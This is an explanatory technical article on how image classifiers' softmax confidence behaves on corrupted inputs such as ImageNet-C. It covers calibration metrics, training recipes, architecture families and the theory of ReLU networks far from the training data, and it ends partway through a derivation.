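# Why some image classifiers stay confident on corrupted inputs and others become uncertain

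## Softmax confidence, image corruption and the four network families

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "window screen". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers usually train and compare them on ImageNet, a collection with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network also outputs a probability for the class it chooses, called its confidence, which other systems can use. For example, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence.

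Sending low-confidence predictions to a human checker works only if confidence drops when the network starts making mistakes, and noise, blur and compression all cause mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each label about three in four clean photographs correctly. Both mislabel the same grainy picture of a dog, the first with a confidence of 0.95 and the second with 0.30. A user who sends every prediction under 0.5 to a human checker will catch only the second error.

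Image classifiers can differ widely in how confident they are on random noise. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) reports a test of NASNet-A, a large network, on images made of randomly arranged black and white pixels. The network labelled every image "window screen", with more confidence overall than it had on ordinary photographs. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports a test of Inception-v4 on 100 images of random noise, where the leading class, "kite", got an average probability of only 0.084. The two networks have similar accuracy on clean images, which *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists as 82.7% for NASNet-A and 80.2% for Inception-v4. The comparison is loose, because the two tests used different noise images and black and white speckle can look somewhat like a window screen.

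### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by their sum to give probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the confidence is that class's probability.

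If three classes have logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives the first class a probability of 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. Halving the logits to (2, 0.5, 0) lowers that probability to about 0.74, and doubling them to (8, 2, 0) raises it to about 0.997. The first class has the highest probability in all three cases. Scaling the logits can therefore change the confidence a great deal without changing any prediction or the classifier's accuracy. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

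With 1,000 classes, the top logit must exceed the others by a much larger margin for high confidence. If it is 4 and the other 999 are zero, the confidence is only about 0.05. Reaching 0.9 takes a margin of about 9.1. A network therefore stays confident on a corrupted image when the logit for some class, right or wrong, remains above the rest by roughly that much.

Networks do not share a common scale for their logits. Su and colleagues encountered this while studying adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an image to cause an error. They required each attack to raise a wrong class's logit 40 points above all the others. The attack almost never succeeded against one small MobileNet, although by other measures that network was among the easiest to attack. They attributed this to differences in the range of logits between networks, which make a gap of 40 harder to reach on some than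 on others.

A network is calibrated when, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. High confidence is a fault only when it exceeds accuracy, which makes the network overconfident. A network whose confidence is below its accuracy is underconfident. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence on clean images in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, while LeNet, an old five-layer network, was nearly calibrated. On ImageNet, they measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.28 percentage points for one DenseNet and 5.48 for one ResNet.

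Later evidence doesn't support a general rule that more accurate models are worse calibrated, though that was a natural conclusion in 2017. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 public models and found a weak tendency for more accurate models to have lower calibration error, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before applying softmax. The halving in the example above is T = 2. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, while the predicted class stays the same. T is set to the value that gives the highest probability to the correct labels on images that the network did not train on. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this cut the two ImageNet mismatches to 1.99 and 1.86 points. However, they assumed that the images used to fit T come from the same source as the images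 the network classifies later, which is not true when the later images are corrupted.

### ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence about corrupted images rests on one benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation photographs and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
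- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, making 75 versions of the validation set. Where possible, the damage varies from picture to picture, so no two images have the same fog. Every file is also a lightly compressed JPEG, so even the "Gaussian noise" images contain a little compression damage. Networks under test are not allowed to train on these corruptions. A smaller companion dataset, CIFAR-10-C, applies the same idea to the ten-class CIFAR-10 pictures.

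Some of the 15 corruption types are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network against AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep-learning era in image recognition. For each type, they added up a network's error rates at the five severities and divided by AlexNet's total. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, which is 100 for AlexNet by definition. A second score, the relative mean corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only how much corruption increases the error.

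Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative score rose from 100 to 105. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted pictures because it did better on all pictures, and corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 was one exception, with a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mean corruption error (73.4) and relative score (92.8).

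Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy on ImageNet-C by accuracy on clean images. On that measure, AlexNet keeps 34% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%. Across their 326 models, the share kept rises with clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.62). The 2019 finding that robustness had barely changed therefore depends partly on subtracting rather than dividing. With either method, though, performance on corrupted images is closely tied to performance on clean ones.

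The corruption errors measure only accuracy, so they would be identical for two networks that made the same predictions, even if one had a confidence of 0.99 throughout and the other 0.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to use predicted probabilities in their companion benchmark on small image changes, because networks differ in calibration. Neither calibration nor robustness to corruption seems to be a reliable guide to the other. In Hesse and colleagues' survey, the rank correlation between calibration error and the share of accuracy kept under corruption was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

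A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the error rates show how far confidence would have to fall. Calculated from the published scores and averaged over the five severities, ResNet-50's error rate is about 71% on images with Gaussian noise and about 32% on images with changed brightness. If it were calibrated, its average confidence would be about 0.29 on the noisy images and 0.68 on those with changed brightness.

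Confidence usually falls as corruption gets more severe, as it did on average for every model that *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) tested on ImageNet-C. "Staying confident" on corrupted images therefore mostly means that a network's confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy. The confidence that remains still helps separate right from wrong predictions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) measured this on ImageNet-C as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score was between 0.849 and 0.863 for the four groups of corruption, where 0.5 would be guessing. It does not measure calibration, because a network that gave a confidence of 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one would still score a perfect 1.

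### ResNet, Inception, DenseNet and MobileNet

The four families most common in this subject are all convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern. Filters in the next layer combine the resulting maps, called channels, into larger patterns. The families differ mainly in how they connect their layers.

In a ResNet, a skip connection adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Very deep networks had been hard to train because the training signal faded as it passed back through the layers, and skip connections give the signal a shorter path.

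Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side, typically 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels, and stack the results, so one layer can pick up both fine and coarse detail. The first Inception network is also known as GoogLeNet.

DenseNets extend the skip connection by giving each layer in a block the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. Later layers can reuse these outputs, which keeps the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) fairly low.

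MobileNets are designed for phones and other small devices. They reduce computation by splitting each convolution into a depthwise step, which applies one filter to each channel separately, and a 1×1 step, which mixes the channels. An ordinary 3×3 layer with 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights, while the split version has 67,840.

Su and colleagues give these sizes and clean ImageNet accuracies for versions from 2015 to 2017:

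| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 25.7 million | 75.6% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 60.6 million | 77.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 23.9 million | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.2 million | 74.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 29.0 million | 77.6% |
| MobileNet, full size | 4.3 million | 70.9% |
| MobileNet, smallest | 0.5 million | 41.5% |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, so a difference in their confidence is fairly easy to interpret. The smallest MobileNet is wrong on most clean images, so a level of confidence that would suit a ResNet would be far too high for it. A fair assessment has to compare each network's confidence with its own accuracy.

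The standard modern versions of all four families use batch normalization. During training, this step takes the values in each channel over a batch of images, subtracts their average, divides by their spread, and then rescales them with two learned numbers. This keeps the values in a steady range while earlier layers change, which makes deep networks much easier to train. After training, the network normally uses fixed averages stored from the training images. Those averages come from clean photographs, and heavy noise can push a channel's values well away from them.

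Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, don't use most of this. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then use an operation called attention, which lets each patch use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time.

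### One architecture, many checkpoints

"ResNet-50" is the name of an architecture, and models that share it can differ in confidence. People download a checkpoint, which is one set of trained weights for that architecture. The weights depend on the training recipe: the data, the loss function, the length of training, the random alterations applied to the training images, and the targets, which may assign the correct class a probability of 1 or slightly less.

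The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50. One classifies 76.130% of clean test images correctly, and the other, which comes from a newer training recipe, 80.858%. The developers warn that the weights supplied as "best available" may change between versions of the library, so two studies of "the pretrained ResNet-50" may have tested different networks. PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives* explains that the developers also used the new recipe to replace the weights of other models.

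*ResNet strikes back* (2021) presents three training recipes for an unchanged ResNet-50. They last 100, 300 and 600 passes through the training data, and all three replace the usual loss function. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) lists several versions of one vision transformer, ViT-Base. Some were trained on labelled images, others on unlabelled images (using the methods DINO and MAE), and another on images paired with captions.

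The training recipe can affect calibration more than the architecture does. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 architectures under ordinary training and under the three *ResNet strikes back* recipes. On their own combined measure, the average calibration error was 0.0044 with ordinary training, 0.0026 with the 300-pass recipe and 0.0048 with the 100-pass recipe. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers of matched size was much smaller, with averages of 0.0048 and 0.0046. They advise caution about the second comparison, since they could not control the training as well as in their other tests, and averages over many networks can hide large differences between individual ones. Neither comparison measures confidence on corrupted images, but given these figures, it seems hard to attribute a difference between two downloaded networks to their architecture.

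Yet most users take pretrained networks as black boxes, as Sun and Lampert observe, because training one takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Someone who compares a downloaded ResNet-50 with a downloaded DenseNet-121 is usually changing both the architecture and the training recipe, and cannot tell from the result alone which change mattered. Training both networks from scratch on one recipe would help, but that recipe might favor one of them. The *ResNet strikes back* recipes, for instance, were tuned to get the most out of ResNet-50 and might suit a DenseNet less well.

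## How overconfidence on corrupted images is measured

Whether one network looks more overconfident than another can depend on the measure, as three imaginary classifiers show. Each labels 1,000 corrupted photographs, one from every ImageNet class. Network A gets 200 right, and its mean confidence is 0.75. Network B also gets 200 right, but its mean confidence is 0.25. Network C answers "goldfish" every time with a confidence of 0.25, and is right once.

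### Mean confidence and the confidence gap

Mean confidence is a network's confidence averaged over a set of images. Researchers usually calculate it for each corruption severity and plot the results as a curve. Because it needs no labels, they can monitor it on a deployed system, but it doesn't show how high confidence should be. For example, networks B and C have the same mean confidence, although B is right 200 times as often.

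Mean confidence on corrupted images tracks accuracy closely for some networks but not others. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line between the two over 95 ImageNet-C test sets, covering the 15 standard corruption types and four extra ones. The line explained 96% of the variation in accuracy for a DenseNet-121 and 97% for a vision transformer, but only 54% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. A network could fit such a line perfectly and still be miscalibrated, for example if its confidence fell by only half a point for every point of accuracy lost.

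The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for an overconfident network and negative for an underconfident one. It is +0.55 for A, +0.05 for B and about +0.25 for C.

A change in confidence is also hard to interpret without the change in accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) therefore compared losses of confidence at equal losses of accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, then applied the ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities. By interpolating between severities, they estimated that when a corruption lowered accuracy by about 30 points, confidence fell by an average of 18.6 points. The network had been nearly calibrated on clean images (93.4% confidence, 91.0% accuracy), so these figures imply that corruption left it overconfident by roughly 14 points. Uncorrupted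 photographs of unfamiliar kinds of dog, fungus and so on lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but confidence by only 10.8 points.

The confidence gap can miss errors because overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.9 on half of its images and 0.3 on the other half, and is right 60% of the time on both. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero, although every confidence is off by 0.3.

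### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this cancellation by comparing confidence with accuracy separately at different levels of confidence. The procedure is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 15 of equal width, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. Each bin then has an average confidence, conf_m, and a share of correct predictions, acc_m. With n_m images in bin m and n images in total:

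ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Suppose 700 of A's predictions fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.9, and 170 of them are right. The other 300 fall into a second bin with an average confidence of 0.4, and 30 of them are right. The first bin contributes 0.7 × |0.243 − 0.9| = 0.46 and the second contributes 0.3 × |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.09, so A's ECE is 0.55. The ECE of the network whose errors cancelled is 0.3.

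A's ECE equals its confidence gap because A is overconfident in both bins. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the gap, and the two are equal when a classifier is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. This seems common in practice. In the tests by Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, ECE was close to confidence minus accuracy for every network on every dataset.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, however, because the formula takes the absolute difference in each bin. Suppose B, which is 20% accurate, has a confidence of 0.25 on every image, and another network, D, has the same accuracy but a confidence of 0.15 on every image. Both have an ECE of 0.05, although B is overconfident and D is underconfident. A study that reports only ECE can therefore show that a network is badly calibrated on noisy images, but not whether it is overconfident.

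### The optimal temperature as a signed measure

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used temperature scaling to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For each dataset, including each severity of ImageNet-C, they found the temperature that gave the correct labels the highest probability. A temperature above 1 means the network is overconfident on that dataset, since its logits need shrinking, and a temperature below 1 means it is underconfident.

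If each imaginary network gives all its images the same confidence and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, the optimal temperature is the one that brings its confidence to 0.20. That temperature is 1.45 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.94 for D, so B and D are now on opposite sides of 1. C's answers carry no information, so the optimum is to give all 1,000 classes the same probability, which no finite temperature can do.

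Most of the networks that Minderer and colleagues tested were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more so as severity rose. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of convolutional networks, was underconfident on clean images. Corruption pushed it towards overconfidence, which offset its initial underconfidence, so its ECE could fall as the images got worse. When the researchers first corrected each network with a temperature fitted on clean images, this family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for the others.

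Calculating the optimal temperature requires labels for the corrupted images, so it can be used to diagnose a network on a benchmark but not on unlabelled pictures. Because it is a single number for a whole dataset, opposite errors can cancel, as they do in the confidence gap. It also does not directly measure the size of that gap, which can be large in one network and small in another at the same optimal temperature.

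### Two biases in ECE

ECE is estimated from a limited number of images, and Minderer and colleagues describe two ways the estimate goes wrong. One is that binning makes it too low. For example, a bin might hold 100 images with a confidence of 0.62, of which 72 are classified correctly, and 100 with a confidence of 0.68, of which 58 are. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so it adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence is off by 0.10 in each group. Narrower bins reduce this bias.

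ECE is too high when bins contain few images. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct predictions in a bin will differ slightly from the average confidence by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so these differences add up instead of cancelling out. Using more bins makes this bias worse because each bin contains fewer images.

The second bias depends on the network's accuracy. With 100 images in a bin and a true accuracy of 0.5, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.04. With a true accuracy of 0.95, it produces less than 0.02. For a version of ECE that squares the differences, which is easier to analyse, Minderer and colleagues derived the bias exactly. In a bin with n_m images it is

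(1 / n_m) × (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C])

where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. Var[A] equals a(1 − a) for an accuracy of a, so it is largest when the network is right half the time. The covariance is larger when correct predictions have higher confidence than wrong ones. More accurate networks tend to separate the two better, which lowers their bias further.

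The number of bins used to compute ECE can change a study's conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets from the BiT family that differed in size, amount of pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE on clean images changed almost linearly with the error rate, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated. They attribute this to extra bins adding more to the ECE of the less accurate networks.

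The biases matter most when the true calibration error is small. For its main results, that study divided 40,000 clean images into 100 bins of 400, where chance can raise a calibrated network's ECE by as much as about 0.02. One BiT network had an ECE of 0.0185, so the bias could account for a good part of it. But if a network like A has confidence that exceeds its accuracy by 0.55 in a bin, a chance difference of 0.02 or 0.04 will almost never change the sign of that gap, and upward and downward errors cancel. A large ECE under severe corruption is therefore fairly reliable, while small differences between networks on clean or mildly corrupted images are much less reliable.

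There are several partial remedies. Minderer and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of images and looked at accuracy and ECE together. They found that the choice of bins rarely changed the set of networks that no other network beat on both measures. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier that learns to predict the correct label from the network's probabilities, though the result depends on how well that classifier learns.

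### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is also the usual training loss, under the name cross-entropy. The Brier score compares all the probabilities with the ideal answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

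Here p_ik is the probability of class k for image i, and y_ik is the ideal answer. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses this form, which runs from 0 to 2. Lower is better for both measures. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a network gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

The table shows the measures for the imaginary networks and for a network that gives every class a probability of 0.001. As before, each network has the same confidence on every image and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

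| Network | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 6.69 | 1.26 |
| B | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.03 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.19 | 1.06 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

ECE ranks the useless network with equal probabilities first because its confidence and accuracy are both one in a thousand, which makes it perfectly calibrated. The other two measures rank B first. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and log-likelihood and uses ECE as a secondary check.

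A scores better than equal probabilities on log-likelihood, because its 200 correct answers raise the score more than its confident errors lower it, but it scores worse on the Brier score. A single error can also lower the log-likelihood without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, while each image can add at most 2 to the sum used to compute the Brier score.

Both measures combine calibration with accuracy, which makes it hard to isolate overconfidence. A network can score well mainly by being right often, and corruption would worsen its score even if its confidence fell exactly as it should. Minderer and colleagues found that both measures were highly correlated with the error rate, so they fitted a straight line from error rate to score and compared the residuals, which show whether a network does better or worse than its accuracy would predict. The relationships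 between model families were then largely the same as with ECE. Such agreement is good evidence that a result does not come from the choice of bins.

### Kernel measures and the mix of predictions

ECE also depends on how often a network makes each kind of prediction. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, illustrate this with a classifier that gives a probability of 0.3 for one kind of input and 0.6 for another, when the truth is 0.5 for both. Its average error can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the share of each kind in the test set. Corruption also changes the mix of predictions, since it moves many images to lower confidence. ECE may change because predictions made with 0.8 confidence are now correct more or less often, or only because fewer images get 0.8.

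They propose a measure, the conditional kernel calibration error, that is meant to respond only to the first of these. For a given set of predicted probabilities, it compares the labels that occur with the labels the probabilities imply. The calculation uses information from images with similar predictions, as scored by a function called a kernel, so it needs no bins. An earlier measure, the joint kernel calibration error, compares the labels and predictions together, so it gives more weight to predictions that occur more often.

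Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested both measures on a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer (ViT). They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and changed the brightness in steps of 10%, from 50% darker to 50% brighter. The conditional measure barely changed and gave the ViT a lower calibration error at every brightness. The joint measure changed with brightness and gave the ResNet a lower error at some levels and the ViT a lower error at others.

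Part of the reason may be that the joint measure barely distinguished the two networks to begin with. On the full set of clean photographs, their joint scores were the same to the reported precision, while their conditional scores were 0.061 for the ResNet and 0.044 for the ViT. The conditional measure also did better in a consistency test on CIFAR-10, ranking four models correctly in 700 of 1,000 random samples of 500 images. The joint measure ranked them incorrectly in nearly half the samples.

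A steady score is not always desirable, though. The researchers counted it as a success because they expected the link between predictions and labels to survive a change in brightness. Heavy noise can break that link, and a good measure should reflect the break. The comparison also doesn't show whether architecture or training made the ViT better calibrated, since the ResNet was trained on ImageNet and the ViT with SigLIP, a method that uses pairs of images and captions. Like ECE, the conditional measure gives a score of zero to a model that assigns every class the same probability.

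### Entropy of one prediction and of many

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For one image it is −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 9.97 when 1,000 classes share it equally. Per-image entropy is related to confidence but also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided. If the top class has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is 1 bit. If the other half is spread evenly over 999 classes, it is almost 6 bits. Two networks with the same confidence can have very different entropies, so a study that uses confidence may reach different results from one that uses entropy. Like mean confidence, per-image entropy does not depend on whether the answers are right.

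Response-distribution entropy applies the same formula to the shares of images that a network assigns to each class. C assigns every image to "goldfish", so its response-distribution entropy is 0 bits, even though each prediction is uncertain, with a per-image entropy of 8.28 bits. If B assigned one image to each of the 1,000 classes, its response-distribution entropy would be 9.97 bits, but its per-image entropy would be the same as C's. An article that reports "low entropy" on noisy images could therefore mean that each prediction was confident or that the network repeatedly predicted the same class.

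*BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about scientific images, calculates entropy from the models' answers and treats a drop in entropy when images are corrupted as a sign of damage. The calculation needs only the answers, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

The "class entropy" of Deng and colleagues has a similar purpose, but it is the entropy of the full softmax probabilities averaged over all images. For C, this average is the same as each single prediction, so class entropy is 8.28 bits instead of 0. Class entropy can therefore fail to detect a network that makes the same uncertain prediction for every image.

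These measures can reveal failures that confidence does not. Deng and colleagues ranked 65 CIFAR-10 networks on images with the most severe Gaussian noise. The rank correlation between mean confidence and accuracy was only 0.049, so the more confident networks were hardly more accurate than the others. The correlation with accuracy was 0.810 for class entropy and 0.959 for a third measure, which compares the counts of predicted classes with an even spread. The likely explanation is that networks that fail on heavy noise tend to put most images into a few classes, and some do so with high confidence. On blurred ImageNet pictures, however, the correlation for mean confidence was 0.816, so the problem is not the same for every corruption.

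Measures of spread work only if the true classes are themselves spread out. A network that answers "dog" for every picture in a set of dog photographs is correct, even though its predictions all fall in one class. When Deng and colleagues made some ImageNet classes much rarer than others, the measures based on spread alone predicted accuracy poorly, while mean confidence still predicted it well.

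### Separating right from wrong predictions

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* measured how often a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. This score is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of correct predictions kept against the share of wrong predictions kept as the confidence threshold changes. A's predictions fall into two groups, at confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, and its AUROC is 0.59, not much better than guessing.

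The AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence, so correcting a network's average confidence does not help separate its errors from its correct predictions if the ranking stays the same. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes, because its effect on each image's confidence depends on all of that image's logits.

A related measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, tracks the error rate among the predictions a user keeps as the threshold rises. It depends on accuracy as well as on how the predictions are ranked by confidence. When a user rejects low-confidence predictions, accuracy can matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks on clean images, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every penalty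 they tried for a rejected image, as long as the user rejected no more than about 70% of predictions.

### Calibration on clean data as a predictor

Measuring overconfidence on corrupted images takes effort, so it would be useful if calibration on clean data could predict it. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether calibration on clean data predicts the loss of accuracy. They trained many versions of three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. They then compared each version's calibration on the clean training data with the gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

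The score compares versions that differ in a single setting. It is 1 if the calibration measures always rank the versions in the same order as the accuracy gaps, and 0 if there is no relation. Calibration measures as a group scored 0.355 for the Network in Network design, but 0.092 for a 32-layer ResNet and 0.044 for a plain three-layer network. The Network in Network result alone would have been misleading about the other two architectures.

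Nakai and colleagues also used ECE to choose one version from each of 26 sets, some judged on CIFAR-10-C and others on a companion dataset of gradually changing images. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, choosing the version with the lowest ECE scored 0.206 on average, against 0.394 for a random choice. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on clean held-out images did slightly better, at 0.178. When they removed the part of ECE that training loss and training error could explain, the score worsened to 0.307, so much of ECE's usefulness probably came from reflecting how well the network fitted its training data. The adjusted ECE's advantage over simpler measures also depended on which training runs they included, and they found no stable benefit specific to calibration.

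The target in these tests was loss of accuracy, not overconfidence. A version can have a small accuracy gap because it also did poorly on the training data. The experiments don't show whether calibration on clean images predicts calibration on corrupted ones.

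## What theory predicts about confidence away from the training data

Corruption moves an image away from the photographs in a network's training set, and theory seems to make opposite predictions about how this affects confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a wide range of networks become almost certain of one class as an input is scaled up without limit. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. If all classes are equally common, that guess gives each class about the same probability, so confidence is very low.

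Both results can hold because inputs can differ from the training data in many ways. Confidence depends on whether the features that reach the last layer grow or shrink, and whether they still match the weights of one class.

### Why scaling an input drives confidence to 1

Most convolutional networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The other layers are linear or nearly linear. As long as the same ReLUs output zero, each logit is an affine function of the image, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into finitely many regions, with one affine function per logit in each region. This holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, average pooling and max pooling.

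The proof follows an input x as a multiplier α grows:

1. Each region is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The ray αx therefore cannot leave a region and return later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
2. In that final region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights on the pixel values and a_k is a constant.
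3. Let c be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over another class j is α(v_c · x − v_j · x) + (a_c − a_j). The first part grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence approaches 1.

If v_c · x is 0.5 larger for one class than for each of the other 999, and the constants are the same for every class, the confidence in that class is about 0.002 at α = 1, 0.96 at α = 20 and almost exactly 1 at α = 40.

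Step 3 of the argument requires a single winning class. If no two classes have identical weights v_k in the final region, ties occur only for a negligible set of inputs. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The winning class may differ from the one the network chose for the original image. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the result, because dividing the logits by T only makes the winning class's lead grow T times more slowly.

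Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored points, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from its training data. Softmax alone therefore does not explain high confidence far from the data.

Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that is nearly flat for very negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to fit x², and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. These networks predicted a number instead of a class, but the result suggests that GELU alone would not stop logits from growing.

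### What bounded pixel values change

No image corruption can move an image arbitrarily far along the ray, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If the highest value in an image is 0.8, the image can be multiplied by at most 1.25 before that value exceeds 1. Hein and colleagues note that, for this reason, their theorem does not directly apply to images.

They also scaled up images of uniformly random pixels, increasing α until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a LeNet trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For ResNets it was 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the allowed range, but after the researchers moved them back into it, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

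The theorem does not explain that last result, because forcing the values back into range moves an image off the ray. If this means clipping each value at 1, scaling by 8.1 pushes about 88% of uniformly random values to the maximum, leaving a mostly bright image with scattered darker values. The experiment shows that valid but strange images can produce very high confidence.

Less extreme noise had a different effect. The researchers smoothed random or shuffled pixels and stretched the result to fill the allowed range:

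| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.01 |

Confidence was lower on noise than on real images in every case, but far above what equal probabilities would give. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the CIFAR-10 training set and rewarded equal probabilities on them, confidence on such noise fell to 0.100, about what equal probabilities would give across ten classes, while the test error stayed at 8.87%. The theorem applies to the network with or without this training, so it does not determine confidence on images within the valid range.

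### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

The optimal constant solution is the single prediction that minimizes training loss when a network ignores its input. For cross-entropy, let f_k be the share of training images in class k and p_k the constant probability for that class. The average loss is

L = −Σ_k f_k ln p_k, with Σ_k p_k = 1

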